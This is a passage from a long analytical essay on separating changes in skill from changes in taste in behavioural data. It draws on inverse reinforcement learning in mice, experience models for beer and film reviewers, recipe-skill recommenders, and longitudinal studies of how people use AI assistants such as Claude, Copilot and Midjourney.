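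Later work has mostly refined models of how wants change. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled each mouse as switching between a few distinct states, each with its own rewards. Three states were enough to describe the ten thirsty mice, which spent only about 30–40% of their time seeking water. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also offers an alternative to slowly drifting weights and tests it on the same maze data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) adds that an animal's choices depend on what it did before as well as where it is now. This brings the model closer to describing a learner, although a mouse can respond to its past without becoming more skilled.

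A person's goals are harder to infer when we allow for the possibility that they change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards can vary, the ambiguity can recur at every time step, and proposes looking for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. This is sensible for a person whose values are mostly stable. But if we assume Ana's competence is constant, even that explanation must include at least one change, and it will be wrong if she only learned to cook.

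Jha and colleagues left out the first 20 minutes of each animal's data because the mice were still learning the maze. This works well for mice, which learn the maze and then run around it for hours. An assistant can't do the same with Ana, because she becomes a beginner again whenever she tries a new kind of dish, and the months when she is learning most may also be the months when her tastes change.

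| Kind of model | What can change | What stays fixed | How Ana's move to slow dishes looks | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a learner, and the gradient-based methods | Competence | The goal | Progress toward what she always wanted | A new goal passes for skill |
| Inverse contextual bandits | Beliefs about what works | The true reward | She found out that slow dishes suit her | A new goal or a new rule passes for knowledge |
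| Assistive bandit | What she knows about her own likes | The likes themselves | She discovered a liking she already had | A new taste passes for a discovery |
| Time-varying rewards | Wants | Competence and choice consistency | She wants something new | New skill passes for a new want |

Ashwood and colleagues suggest applying their method to the liver data that Hüyük and colleagues used, to recover the hidden goals of policy-makers or doctors. Their method might well find a similar rise, fall and second rise in the weight of the two blood tests. The curve would then describe what the decision-makers wanted, whereas Hüyük and colleagues took it to describe what they believed. The record of who received which liver would fit both interpretations.

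## Experience and taste in recommender data

Unlike Ana's assistant, review sites have records of many thousands of people who took up the same interest and kept at it for years. If their ratings change in the same way as they gain experience, regardless of when they started, the shared pattern might show how experience affects taste. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, looked for such a pattern in about 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films by some 1.1 million people. They think it would be a mistake, for example, to recommend the classic film *Seven Samurai* to someone just because that person enjoys action films, although the same person may enjoy it later, "once they are ready".

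### Five recommenders and a one-way rule

A standard recommender predicts a rating by adding up four numbers: the average of all ratings, how generous this user tends to be, how well people rate this product, and how well the product matches the user. To estimate the match, the system scores users and products on a few hidden dimensions, which it works out from the ratings. If one dimension happens to track bitterness, a bitter beer gets a higher predicted rating for users who score high on that dimension.

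This kind of system ignores dates. McAuley and Leskovec replaced it with five recommenders, one for each experience level, so that all four numbers can change as a user moves up. A penalty keeps neighboring levels similar. Each rating belongs to one level, and a user's level can rise over time but never fall. Users can start at any level and may never reach the top.

The system infers experience levels without labels by alternating between two steps until the levels stop changing. In one, it fits each of the five recommenders to the ratings currently assigned to its level. In the other, it reassigns each user's ratings to levels to minimize total prediction error under the no-decline rule.

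Suppose a drinker called Mia has rated four beers, and there are only two levels. The squared errors are:

| | 1st beer | 2nd beer | 3rd beer | 4th beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner recommender | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expert recommender | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the system could pick the better recommender for each beer separately, it would use the expert one only for the third, for a total error of 0.7. But Mia would then fall back to beginner at the fourth, which the model doesn't allow. The best permitted assignment is two beginner ratings followed by two expert ones, for a total error of 0.8. This counts her fourth rating as an expert's, even though it looks slightly more like a beginner's.

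With five levels and hundreds of ratings, there are far too many assignments to list. Instead, the system searches the table for the lowest-total path from left to right that never drops a level. For each cell, it keeps only the lowest-total path to that cell, which it can work out from the previous column.

### Whose clock, and how fast

McAuley and Leskovec compared four versions of the model to test whether people change on their own schedules or along with everyone else. The versions differ only in what moves a rating from one level to the next. The table gives the mean squared error on users' most recent reviews, with all ratings rescaled to a maximum of five.

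| Model | RateBeer | Amazon films |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender, no change over time | 0.496 | 1.379 |
| Whole community moves up, at fixed intervals | 0.458 | 1.371 |
| Each user moves up, at fixed intervals | 0.477 | 1.376 |
| Whole community moves up, at a learned pace | 0.458 | 1.371 |
| Each user moves up, at a learned pace | 0.406 | 1.051 |

On average across the data sets, the model that learned a separate pace for each user reduced error by 14% compared with the standard recommender and by 10% compared with the next-best model. On a random sample of each user's reviews, the reductions were 17% and 13%. With fixed intervals, giving each user a separate timeline worked slightly worse than using one timeline for the whole community. Nearly all the extra gain came from letting the pace differ between users.

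That is good evidence against a single schedule for everyone, but weaker evidence that individuals change. Because users can start at any level, the model can put two people at different levels from their first review and leave them there. Some of the improvement may therefore come from sorting people into groups with different tastes.

The comparison also leaves out an important alternative, a model published in 2009 by the computer scientist Yehuda Koren. It lets tastes drift gradually over calendar time in any direction, and it does not model skill. McAuley and Leskovec credit work of this kind with much of the progress in the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict film ratings. All four versions of their own model move users through the same five stages in the same order. None lets one person's taste drift in its own direction, so the results cannot show that "experience" explains ratings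 better than personal drift would.

### Lagers and strong ales

The fitted levels show how acquired tastes appear in ratings. On RateBeer, a beer review site, users at the highest level rated almost all strong ales higher than users at the lowest level did, and almost all lagers lower. The gap for a single beer could reach half a star.

The gaps are smaller for whole styles. Compared with the average beer, beginners scored pale lagers about 0.52 lower and experts scored them 0.63 lower. Beginners scored double IPAs, which are strong and very bitter, 0.26 higher and experts scored them 0.29 higher, so both groups preferred the double IPAs. McAuley and Leskovec found hardly any products that beginners disliked and experts liked. In these data, an acquired taste is mostly something experts like more than beginners do, unlike Leo's move from hating Schoenberg to loving him. Perhaps people who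 can't stand bitter beer seldom join a beer site.

The researchers say that experts are more extreme, rating the best products higher and the worst products lower than beginners do, although the wine data did not show this pattern. They also find that experts agree more with one another about the same product. These two findings are largely the same. The researchers report that experts and beginners have similar average ratings and spread their ratings about equally widely. If so, greater agreement about each product must push the product averages further apart.

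Suppose four drinkers each give one beer a 5 and another a 3. If all four prefer the ale, the ale averages 5 and the lager 3. If one of them prefers the lager, the averages are 4.5 and 3.5. The first group's averages are more extreme, even though everyone in both groups used the same two scores. There are fewer dissenters among the experts, possibly because former dissenters learned to notice what the others notice, came to like what the others like, learned which beers the site's users admire, or stopped posting.

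This also removes an apparent conflict with *Reviewing Experts’ Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers*, in which Nguyen, Wang and colleagues found that reviewers on TripAdvisor, Qunar and Yelp avoid extreme ratings more as they gain expertise. They found this within the same person as well as between people. Individuals can become more restrained while the average ratings of products move apart. Other results seem to depend on the site. Banerjee and Chua found that reviewers on the film site IMDb gave significantly higher ratings as novices than they did later, whereas McAuley and Leskovec found no significant difference between beginners' and experts' average ratings.

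Experts were also easier to predict, but the error did not fall steadily with experience. On RateBeer it was 0.49 at the lowest level and 0.30 at the highest, with a peak of 0.53 at level four, just below expert. Users at that level were the least predictable in three of the five data sets.

People who left the sites started at about the same experience level as those who stayed but advanced more slowly. McAuley and Leskovec suggest that failing to gain experience may drive people away. It is equally possible that some people left because they never shared the tastes common on the site. The model would classify them as slow learners, and their departure would make the remaining experts appear to agree more.

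### What the levels measure

McAuley and Leskovec call "experience" an interpretation of a hidden quantity, and they don't claim that experts rate products better or more accurately. Their caution is justified, because a higher level doesn't have to mean more of anything. The five levels are ordered stages, and they can fit any series of changes that many users go through in the same order, even a rise followed by a fall. Northeastern University describes a study of wine, beer and cosmetics reviewers whose confidence dipped and later recovered. A five-level model of those reviews could put the least confident users in the middle level, above users in the first.

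The model can't move a user back to an earlier experience level. If Mia drinks strong ales for five years and then goes back to lagers for good, her later reviews still count as an expert's. Her return to lagers would either show up as prediction error or gradually shift the model's estimate of what experts like. McAuley and Leskovec adopted this rule so that all users would evolve in one direction. The absence of reversals in their results follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence that people's tastes don't revert.

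Learning a site's customs is also a one-way change that each user goes through at their own pace. McAuley and Leskovec give the example of a wine site where the scale runs from 1 to 100 but hardly anyone rates below 85. A newcomer's ratings will shift once they learn this, even though the wine tastes the same to them as before. McAuley and Leskovec also ask whether BeerAdvocate's experts would still count as experts on RateBeer, which matters because an ability to taste hops should carry over to another site but knowledge of local customs should not.

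Reviewers can also see each other's scores. In *When Sheep Shop*, Lederrey and West (2018) studied herding, the tendency to follow earlier ratings of the same product. They point out that ordinary rating data cannot show how someone would have rated a product without seeing the earlier scores. If Mia checks a beer's average score before she pours it, she can come to agree with the experts without learning anything about beer.

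McAuley and Leskovec also wonder whether a system could suggest sequences of products that help a user become an expert. If it suggested the sequences that earlier users had followed, it would have the same problem as Ana's assistant when it learns from choices it prompted.

### Learning to write like the site

Language gives a cleaner view of conformity than ratings do, because adopting a convention such as labeling a beer's smell "S" instead of "aroma" doesn't make anyone a better taster. In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tracked such conventions in the two beer communities that McAuley and Leskovec used. According to the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), they built a statistical model of each community's language for every month, then measured how far each post departed from that month's model.

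New members at first adapted to the community's language, then stopped. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, they typically stopped a third of the way through their time in the community, whether they stayed one year or ten. An assistant couldn't use this to tell which stage a current user is in, because it would have to know when the user will leave.

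So people on these sites go through a shared change, each on their own timeline, that has nothing to do with tasting skill. A model that interprets such changes as experience may be partly measuring this one. The study also shows that a member who stops adapting can seem to change, because the community's language keeps moving away from theirs. The same could happen with ratings. If Mia's scores drift away from the site's average in her sixth year, it may be because the other users changed.

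The life cycle may not hold everywhere. *All Who Wander* (2015) found that people who take part in several communities did not move away from a community's language later on, and kept getting closer to it when the comparison included common content words. The people who left mimicked the community's language better than those who stayed, so leaving is poor evidence that someone didn't learn.

### Experience in the words of a review

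It is hard to tell from a score of 3 why someone gave it, but the text of the review may help. In *Item Recommendation with Evolving User Preferences and Experience* (2017), Mukherjee, Lamba and Weikum inferred users' experience from their vocabulary as well as their ratings. In their model, users at each level of experience have typical words and are interested in particular aspects of a product, such as a film's plot or narrative style. From one review to the next, a user either stays at the same level or moves up by one. In beer reviews, the lowest level's words included "bad", the next level's "sweet" and "bitter", and the level after that "caramel finish". On 12.7 million ratings, the model's error was 5% to 35% lower than that of several competing models.

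A beer reviewer who writes "caramel finish" has probably noticed a detail that the word "bad" would leave out, so the phrase is some evidence of skill. But such phrases are also the site's house style. Before building their model, Mukherjee and colleagues used outside measures of experience to check that writing style varies with it. For BeerAdvocate they used the site's points, which depend partly on likes from other users, and for Amazon they used helpfulness votes on reviews. Both measures depend at least partly on other members' approval of the writing.

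An example from Mukherjee and colleagues shows how easily a taste can be mistaken for a lack of skill. They compare three reviewers of *Memento*, a film that tells much of its story in reverse. One makes fun of the film by writing the review backwards, another prefers *The Dark Knight* because *Memento* was "very complicated", and a third admires how *Memento* unravels. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the third as the most mature. That may be right about these three people, but a film scholar could follow every scene and still think the reversal is a gimmick.

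*Continuous Experience-aware Language Model* (Mukherjee, Günnemann and Weikum, 2017) relaxes the one-way rule by letting experience vary continuously, using a formula that economists use for stock prices. Each user has their own trend and their own amount of random variation around it, so experience can dip. The motivating case is an experienced user who writes a series of expert reviews and then a sloppy one. The new model's error was about 11% to 36% lower than that of the earlier experience models. It would also handle Mia's return to lagers better than they do if her reviews became simpler too, but it would treat the change as a loss of experience. It cannot represent the possibility that she has tried everything and likes lager best.

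### Hard dishes and skilled cooks

Beer ratings make skill and taste hard to tell apart, partly because no one can fail at drinking a beer, whereas a cook can fail at a recipe. In *Toward Recommendation for Upskilling* (2020), Umemoto, Milo and Kitsuregawa set out to estimate users' skill and items' difficulty separately, without any ratings. They assumed that people usually pick things within their ability, so the skill of the people who choose a recipe indicates how difficult it is. In the simplest version, a recipe's difficulty is the average skill level of its cooks. On a scale from 1 to 5, a recipe gets a 3 if half of its cooks are at level 1 and half at level 5.

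The researchers tested the model on data from a Japanese recipe site where about 6,000 users had reported cooking 115,000 dishes. From level two to level four, people chose recipes that took longer and had more steps, as expected. But people at the lowest level chose recipes about as complex as those chosen at the middle level. The researchers suggest that novices couldn't tell which recipes were too hard for them. This violated the assumption behind the difficulty estimates, since a dish that is too hard for beginners but popular with them will look easier than it is.

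The keen-beginner reading of Ana's record would also predict this. A model that infers ability from the difficulty of chosen dishes would move her up a level in August because she chose stews, whether or not they turned out well. Umemoto and colleagues conclude that the model needs information on whether people were satisfied with what they made, which the recipe data did not include.

In the film data, release dates distorted the model's first set of skill levels. People tend to watch new releases, so recent films are concentrated late in their histories. The top skill level was full of films like *Iron Man* and *Avatar*, and *Casablanca* was among the most common films at the lowest level. The researchers then removed every film released after the data began, so that users could have watched any remaining film at any time. Although the viewers were the same, *Casablanca* moved to the highest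 level, alongside *Citizen Kane*.

The beer results agree with the earlier work. Average alcohol content rose from 5.8% at the lowest level to 7.5% at the highest. But the researchers describe the release-date filter only for films. If breweries brought out more strong beers during the decade the data covers, part of that rise could come from the change in which beers were available.

Umemoto and colleagues could check their skill estimates against true skill only in artificial data, where the correlation was 0.82. Cutting each person's history into five equal parts gave 0.35. The artificial users chose within their ability by design, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method works for beginners who don't. KAKEN's *A Study on Recommender Systems for Improving User Skills* describes a follow-up project that aimed to recommend things that suit a person's tastes and also build their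 skill. That requires separate estimates of taste and skill, because a recipe may suit Ana's ability but be for a dish she doesn't want to eat.

### A "skill" that belongs to the recommender

Recommenders built on language models can keep notes on a user in plain words, so they could in principle record "likes stew, can't make it yet". *SAGER* (Tao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as one that updates its memory of each user's preferences but reasons about every user in the same way. It instead keeps a document for each user, called a policy skill, which holds the person's preferences, behavior patterns and criteria for choosing. The "skill" is the system's guide to recommending things to that user, not an estimate of what the user can do.

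After each choice, a language model revises the document under fixed rules. A new preference starts at low confidence, and each choice that confirms it raises that confidence by one step, to medium and then to high. A choice that clearly contradicts a preference lowers its confidence by one step but never deletes the preference. High-confidence preferences from the user's earlier history drop only after several contradictions. To rank options, the system uses only a summary of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) drawn from preferences at medium confidence or above. With the small model that Tao and colleagues tested, summaries longer than about 100 tokens made recommendations worse.

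Suppose this system had followed Ana since January, with "quick dinners" at high. After her first stew, the system would add "slow-cooked food" at low. After her second, it would raise that entry to medium and include it in the summary. After enough stews, it would lower "quick dinners" to medium and then to low. The document would eventually list slow-cooked food as something Ana likes, whether she had learned to cook or her values had changed.

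One of the rules does protect against mistaking a lack of skill for a dislike. The system never treats an unchosen option as disliked, so it would not have recorded in January that Ana dislikes stew.

### What ratings leave out

Mia's move toward strong ales appears in the data as a difference between her earlier ratings of some beers and her later ratings of others. McAuley and Leskovec assume that each user reviews a product only once, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that repeat reviews are rare. If Mia rated the same ale every year, the analyst could compare her new score with her earlier one instead of using strangers' ratings to work out what a beginner would have thought of it. The site would have to hide her old score and other users' scores, or she might just repeat them.

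A higher score for the same ale would still not show whether she tastes more in it or simply likes it more. To distinguish the two, the site would need a task with a right answer. It could serve her three glasses, two from the same bottle, and ask her to find the odd one out. If she got better at this while her ratings stayed the same, her skill would have grown without a change in her taste. If her ratings rose but her accuracy did not, a change in taste would be the better explanation, at least for the flavors the test covers.

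The site would also have to ask separately how good the beer was and how much she enjoyed it, because the answers can differ. *Emotionally Numb* (Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 6 million observations from more than 700,000 consumers and found that people respond with less intense emotion as they become experts. The abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does expertise make consumers emotionally numb?* (2021), adds that the effect also appeared when the researchers followed the same consumers over time, in fields including wine and beer. They could produce the effect in novices by giving them an expert's way of organizing what they perceive. It faded when experts set that way of thinking aside and, as Kellogg Insight reports, concentrated on their feelings. An expert may therefore enjoy a beer she gives five stars less than a beginner enjoys one he gives four. If taste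 is what a person enjoys, a star rating measures it badly for the people whose taste has supposedly developed the most.

The data on cooks don't record whether the dish came out as intended or whether the cook was glad to have tried it. The closest record in this research comes from the language-exchange site that Umemoto and colleagues also studied, where native speakers correct learners' writing. The average number of corrections per corrector fell from 5.1 at the lowest level to 2.6 at the highest, while the articles stayed about the same length. If a learner there switches from diary entries to essays on politics, the topics show the new interest and the corrections give separate evidence about the learner's English, as long as the analyst allows for essays being harder to write.

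## Telling a person's change from a change in the users or the tool

Companies that run AI assistants publish figures on how usage changes over time. Most are averages over everyone who used the product in a given month, so they can change a lot even if no individual user's behavior does.

A hypothetical cooking assistant has two types of user. In January, keen cooks pick a slow dish 60% of the time and busy cooks 20% of the time. No user ever becomes more skilled or comes to want anything different.

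| Month | Keen cooks | Busy cooks | Average share of slow dishes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 users, 60% slow | 300 users, 20% slow | 30% | |
| April | 100 users, 60% slow | 100 users, 20% slow | 40% | 200 busy cooks left |
| August | 300 users, 60% slow | 100 users, 20% slow | 50% | 200 keen cooks joined |
| September | 300 users, 70% slow | 100 users, 30% slow | 60% | An update put slow dishes at the top |

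The rise from January to April comes from survivorship, because the average covers only the people who stayed. The rise from April to August is a cohort effect, a difference between people who joined at different times, which is easy to mistake for change over time. In September everyone's choices do shift, but only because people tend to take one of the first suggestions they see.

The monthly averages suggest that people gain interest in slow cooking as they gain experience, but an analyst who compared old accounts with new ones could conclude that they lose interest. In August, users who have been there since January pick slow dishes 40% of the time, and newcomers pick them 60% of the time. Following each person from month to month avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't help with the September update, which changes every record at once.

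Real usage reports have the same problem. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Between January and September 2025, programming became less common as a topic, while society, culture and history became more common. They suggest that existing users broadened their habits and that less technical people joined. Both are plausible, but a random sample of separate conversations can't show how much each contributed.

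### Do people get better at using an assistant?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for signs of learning among users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The report sampled one million conversations over a week in February 2026 from the chat site Claude.ai and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

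The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, but they also brought different tasks. Requests about AI research and startup fundraising came from accounts that were older on average, and requests for haikus and sports scores came from newer ones. The researchers therefore compared longer-standing and newer users within the same narrow task, such as financial analysis of particular companies, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use, the gap was about 4 points.

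So a different mix of tasks doesn't explain the whole gap. Learning might, and Anthropic calls the result consistent with "learning-by-doing". But these controls mostly cover what people asked for and where, and do little to account for differences between the people themselves. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start (a cohort effect), and people who signed up and then left don't appear in the data (survivorship). The report names both as alternative explanations.

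Survivorship alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, on the same tasks, and nobody improves. New users then average 70%. If half of the less successful group quits within six months, the people who remain average 73%.

The report also contains two opposing trends, as in the invented table. For each extra year since signup, users' prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand. Yet across all Claude.ai users, the average fell from 12.2 years of schooling in November to 11.9 in February, as more casual users joined. Both trends could appear if people write more sophisticated prompts with experience while newcomers pull down the average, or equally if early adopters always wrote sophisticated prompts.

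Another weakness is that Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so it had to infer what the user wanted. Someone might get a better rating for the same help because they have learned to state their goals clearly, or because they now ask for things whose success is easier to judge.

### Following the same people

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, instead tracked 11,905 individual people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To find new users, they left out anyone who had used it in the three months before. They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the last part with the first.

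Individual users changed little. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. The changes across the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between more and less active users were about ten times as large.

The population's use of Copilot changed substantially. For example, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12%. To find out why, Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who used Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they started. Those who started later behaved more like the later population, although they had hardly any time to learn. The population trends came mainly from new users with different habits.

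Even in their early conversations, the most active users also completed more tasks and wrote more complex messages than people who would use Copilot less. If an analyst compared users on their fortieth day with users on their first, much of the apparent improvement would arise because most people never reach a fortieth day. Departures distort such comparisons on rating sites too, where people who left had advanced more slowly than those who stayed.

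The completion figures are the weakest part of the study. A small language model labeled each conversation as completed, partially completed or not completed. When the two researchers themselves labeled a test sample from a different collection of chats, they agreed with each other on only 62% of labels. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Many of the disputed conversations had no clear task, such as a user typing just "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the task was. A small rise in completion could mean that people had stopped greeting the chatbot to see what it would do.

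They also point out that individuals may change in different directions, which an average can hide. One person may learn to give the assistant more background and write longer sentences, while another learns that a few words are enough. If both changes are equally large, the average stays flat even though both people have become more competent. So the finding that people changed little on average is weak evidence about whether Ana changed.

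Anthropic found that longer-standing Claude users succeed more often than newer ones, while Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely improved. Both findings could be true if the people who adopt a tool early and keep using it are better at it from the start. The Copilot results make that explanation more likely for Claude as well, but they don't establish it, because the studies differ in product, year, length and measure of success. Nobody in the Copilot study had more than six months of data, so all would have counted as newer users in Anthropic's comparison. If people take a year to become good at using an assistant, the Copilot study would have missed their improvement. Following Claude users from the day they sign up, including the ones who leave, would test the explanation much better.

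Another study also suggests that habits form early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined about 140,000 chatbot sessions by nearly 8,000 users. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. People kept making new kinds of request, roughly two for every three sessions, but within about five sessions they settled on two to four ways of phrasing them.

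Users' phrasing didn't become more alike over time, as might be expected if everyone were discovering what works best. Wording continued to differ more between users than between one user's sessions. The users came from WildChat, a public collection that Hicke and Tomlinson found to have unusually many heavy users, so typical users may behave differently. Still, a stable way of asking is poor evidence of either a considered preference or a skill, because it may just be whatever the person happened to try in the first week.

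### Old prompts on a new model

A new model can disrupt these habits. When users in Zhu and colleagues' data moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again. After an update, an assistant's record of a user therefore mixes changes in how the model answers the same request with changes in what the user requests.

*Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025) separated the two for Midjourney, a program that makes images from written prompts. Midjourney's V4 followed descriptions much more closely than V3. Users responded by writing "realistic" and "detailed" less often, because V4 made realistic, detailed images by default. They used more terms for colors and photography, which V4 handled better. Their prompts also grew by about two content words, from an average of 16.5 in V3.

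Because old versions of Midjourney were still available, Lin could run old prompts on the new model and new prompts on the old one. The experiment went as follows:

1. Take 1,000 sessions from each version, where a session is a run of similar prompts for one picture, and keep the last prompt of each.
2. Match every V3 prompt with a V4 prompt on a similar subject.
3. Run each prompt on both versions.
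4. Have a language model describe the images, and convert each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
5. Measure how far each image has moved from the original V3 result toward the original V4 result.

On a scale where the V3 result is 0 and the V4 result is 100, the averages were:

| | V3 model | V4 model |
|---|---|---|
| V3 prompts | 0 | 20 |
| V4 prompts | 73 | 100 |

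Changing only the model accounts for 20% of the shift, and changing only the prompts accounts for 73%. Lin attributes the remaining 7% to the new prompts having slightly more effect on the new model than on the old one.

The experiment measured how much the images changed, not whether they got better, so it doesn't show that users' growing skill produced 73% of the improvement. The matched prompts also came from separate projects, so some of the 73% may reflect differences in what people wanted to draw. Two batches of V3 prompts matched in the same way would still produce different images, and the prompts would account for all of the difference. Survivorship may also bias the results, because the sample came from 500 users who had each written at least 50 prompts in every version from V3 to V6.

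*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) made a similar swap between two versions of another image generator, DALL-E, but measured performance. It attributes a substantial share of the gain to users rewriting their prompts, although better prompts helped only to a limited extent with the older model.

An assistant that learns preferences from requests could mistake these changes in wording for changes in taste. A Midjourney user who stopped typing "realistic" probably wanted realistic images as much as ever. One who started asking for neon colors may have wanted them all along but had learned that asking V3 for them didn't work. In the choice model, the update raised p, the chance of success, for prompts with color words.

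Moving to another product can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had one human prompt. Some of this gap may exist because different people prefer different products, but someone who switched from chat to Claude Code could easily seem to have become more willing to delegate.

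The developers of Ana's assistant could use Lin's method. If they kept the January version, they could give it her August requests and see how much of the change in its suggestions came from the update. But they couldn't go back and show Ana the August suggestions in January, so they wouldn't learn what she would have chosen then.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code can read files, edit programs and run commands. When Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) came out in February, the default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn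 is the work that Claude does before it stops or the user stops it.)

These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that any individual changed. The data covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, someone would have needed to average about five a day. Users this active may have worked differently from the start.

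But suppose a programmer called Nadia did change in this way. In October she approved every action herself and rarely interrupted Claude. By February she was letting Claude work without asking for approval and interrupting it more often. At least three explanations fit her record.

She may have become more skilled at supervising Claude and no longer need to check each step, because she can see when the work is going wrong. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to intervene. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some indirect support. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. But the study compares sessions, so it doesn't show people improving. Its expertise rating also depended partly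 on whether the user tended to correct Claude, so the study can't independently show that corrections are a sign of skill.

Or Nadia may trust Claude more, which is a change of belief. If she has seen Claude work safely a hundred times, she may have good reason to stop checking, or she may have missed the failures. Anthropic takes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign that trust builds up steadily. But the average would also rise gradually if each user switched to automatic approval overnight, on different days.

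The third explanation is about what Nadia wants. She may always have preferred to let Claude work alone and only found the setting in November, in which case her record changed without any change in her preference. Or she may once have enjoyed controlling every detail of her code and since come to care more about the finished program.

Longer turns may explain part of the rise in interruptions, which otherwise seems to favor skill or caution over blind trust. Suppose Nadia always stops Claude at one action in 200. With 10 actions per turn, she interrupts about 5% of turns. If she gives Claude larger jobs that take 19 actions per turn, she interrupts about 9%, although she is no more watchful than before. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

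Her approvals are also hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts, so manual approval may be a habit rather than careful review. Because auto mode is now the default, later users can skip manual approval without having chosen to.

The reasons for Nadia's interruptions would be more informative than their number. Across 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through. If Nadia's extra interruptions were mostly corrections that fixed real errors, that would support the skill explanation. If she kept stopping work that was going as she had asked, because she now wanted a different program, a change in what she wants would be the more likely explanation.

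## Evidence that separates skill from preference

Nadia's interruptions would be easier to interpret if she gave her reasons. Ana's list of dishes also needs more information, and the easiest to add is how each dish turned out. The skill reading of her record is that she has learned to make stew, which predicts that 30% of her stews succeeded in January. The value reading is that she could make stew all along and has come to care about it, which predicts 80%.

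That's a large difference, but 7% of January's dinners is only about two stews. If both failed, the evidence favors the skill reading by about 12 to 1, because the probability of two failures is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on that reading and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on the other. If both succeeded, it favors the value reading by about 7 to 1. If one failed and one succeeded, the result barely helps distinguish the two readings.

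In August she makes about 24 stews, and the skill and value readings both predict that about 19 succeed. August's results would still show whether she is a keen beginner, who cares far more about stew than before but can't yet make it, because then only about seven would succeed. To separate the other two readings, the assistant needs January's results, so it has to record them before it has any reason to think they matter.

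The two January stews may also be unusual, because Ana probably tried them on free evenings, when she had the best chance of success. If the assistant talked her through them, the results partly reflect its help. Unless a stew clearly failed, someone has to judge whether it succeeded. Ana can do that, but her standards may have changed by August.

### A stew she doesn't have to cook

The assistant could take skill out of the choice by offering Ana a good stew ready-made, at the same cost as the ingredients. Her chance of success is then 1, so she compares the full worth of a stew with the quick dish, which is worth 5. The choice model, with β still at 1, gives these chances that she accepts:

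| Reading | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: she learned to make stew | 95% | 95% |
| Value: she came to care about stew | 12% | 95% |
| Keen beginner: she cares far more but still can't make it | 95% | almost 100% |

In January, one acceptance would favor the skill reading over the value reading by 8 to 1, and one refusal would favor the value reading by about 19 to 1. The assistant could therefore learn about as much from a single offer as from a month of results. By August the same offer can't distinguish the two readings, because a stew is worth 8 to her on both.

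Offering Ana a bought stew changes more than her chance of success. Part of what she values in a stew may be the satisfaction of having made it. If that satisfaction accounts for 4 of the stew's value of 8, a bought stew is worth only 4 to her and she accepts 27% of the time, so a cook who lacks skill looks like one who doesn't care for stew. The assistant could also make the opposite mistake. If Ana could already make stew in January and loved eating it, but hated giving up the evening to cook, she would accept the bought stew and the assistant would wrongly conclude that she lacked the skill to make it.

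Offering Ana both dishes ready-made removes the lost evening as a factor. But her choice then shows only what she wants to eat, not whether she has come to value patient cooking for its own sake.

### Surveys joined to purchase records

Marketing researchers often use years of supermarket scanner data on household purchases to try to infer what shoppers have learned. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) describe the usual approach in *Learning Models*. A shopper starts with a guess about a brand's quality. Each use gives a noisy signal of the true quality, and the shopper averages the signals with the original guess, giving more weight to whatever is less uncertain. Suppose Ana expects a brand of soup stock to be a 5, and is as unsure of that guess as she would be of the signal from a single use. If her first carton is a 9, she raises her estimate to 7. If the second is also a 9, she raises it to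 about 7.7.

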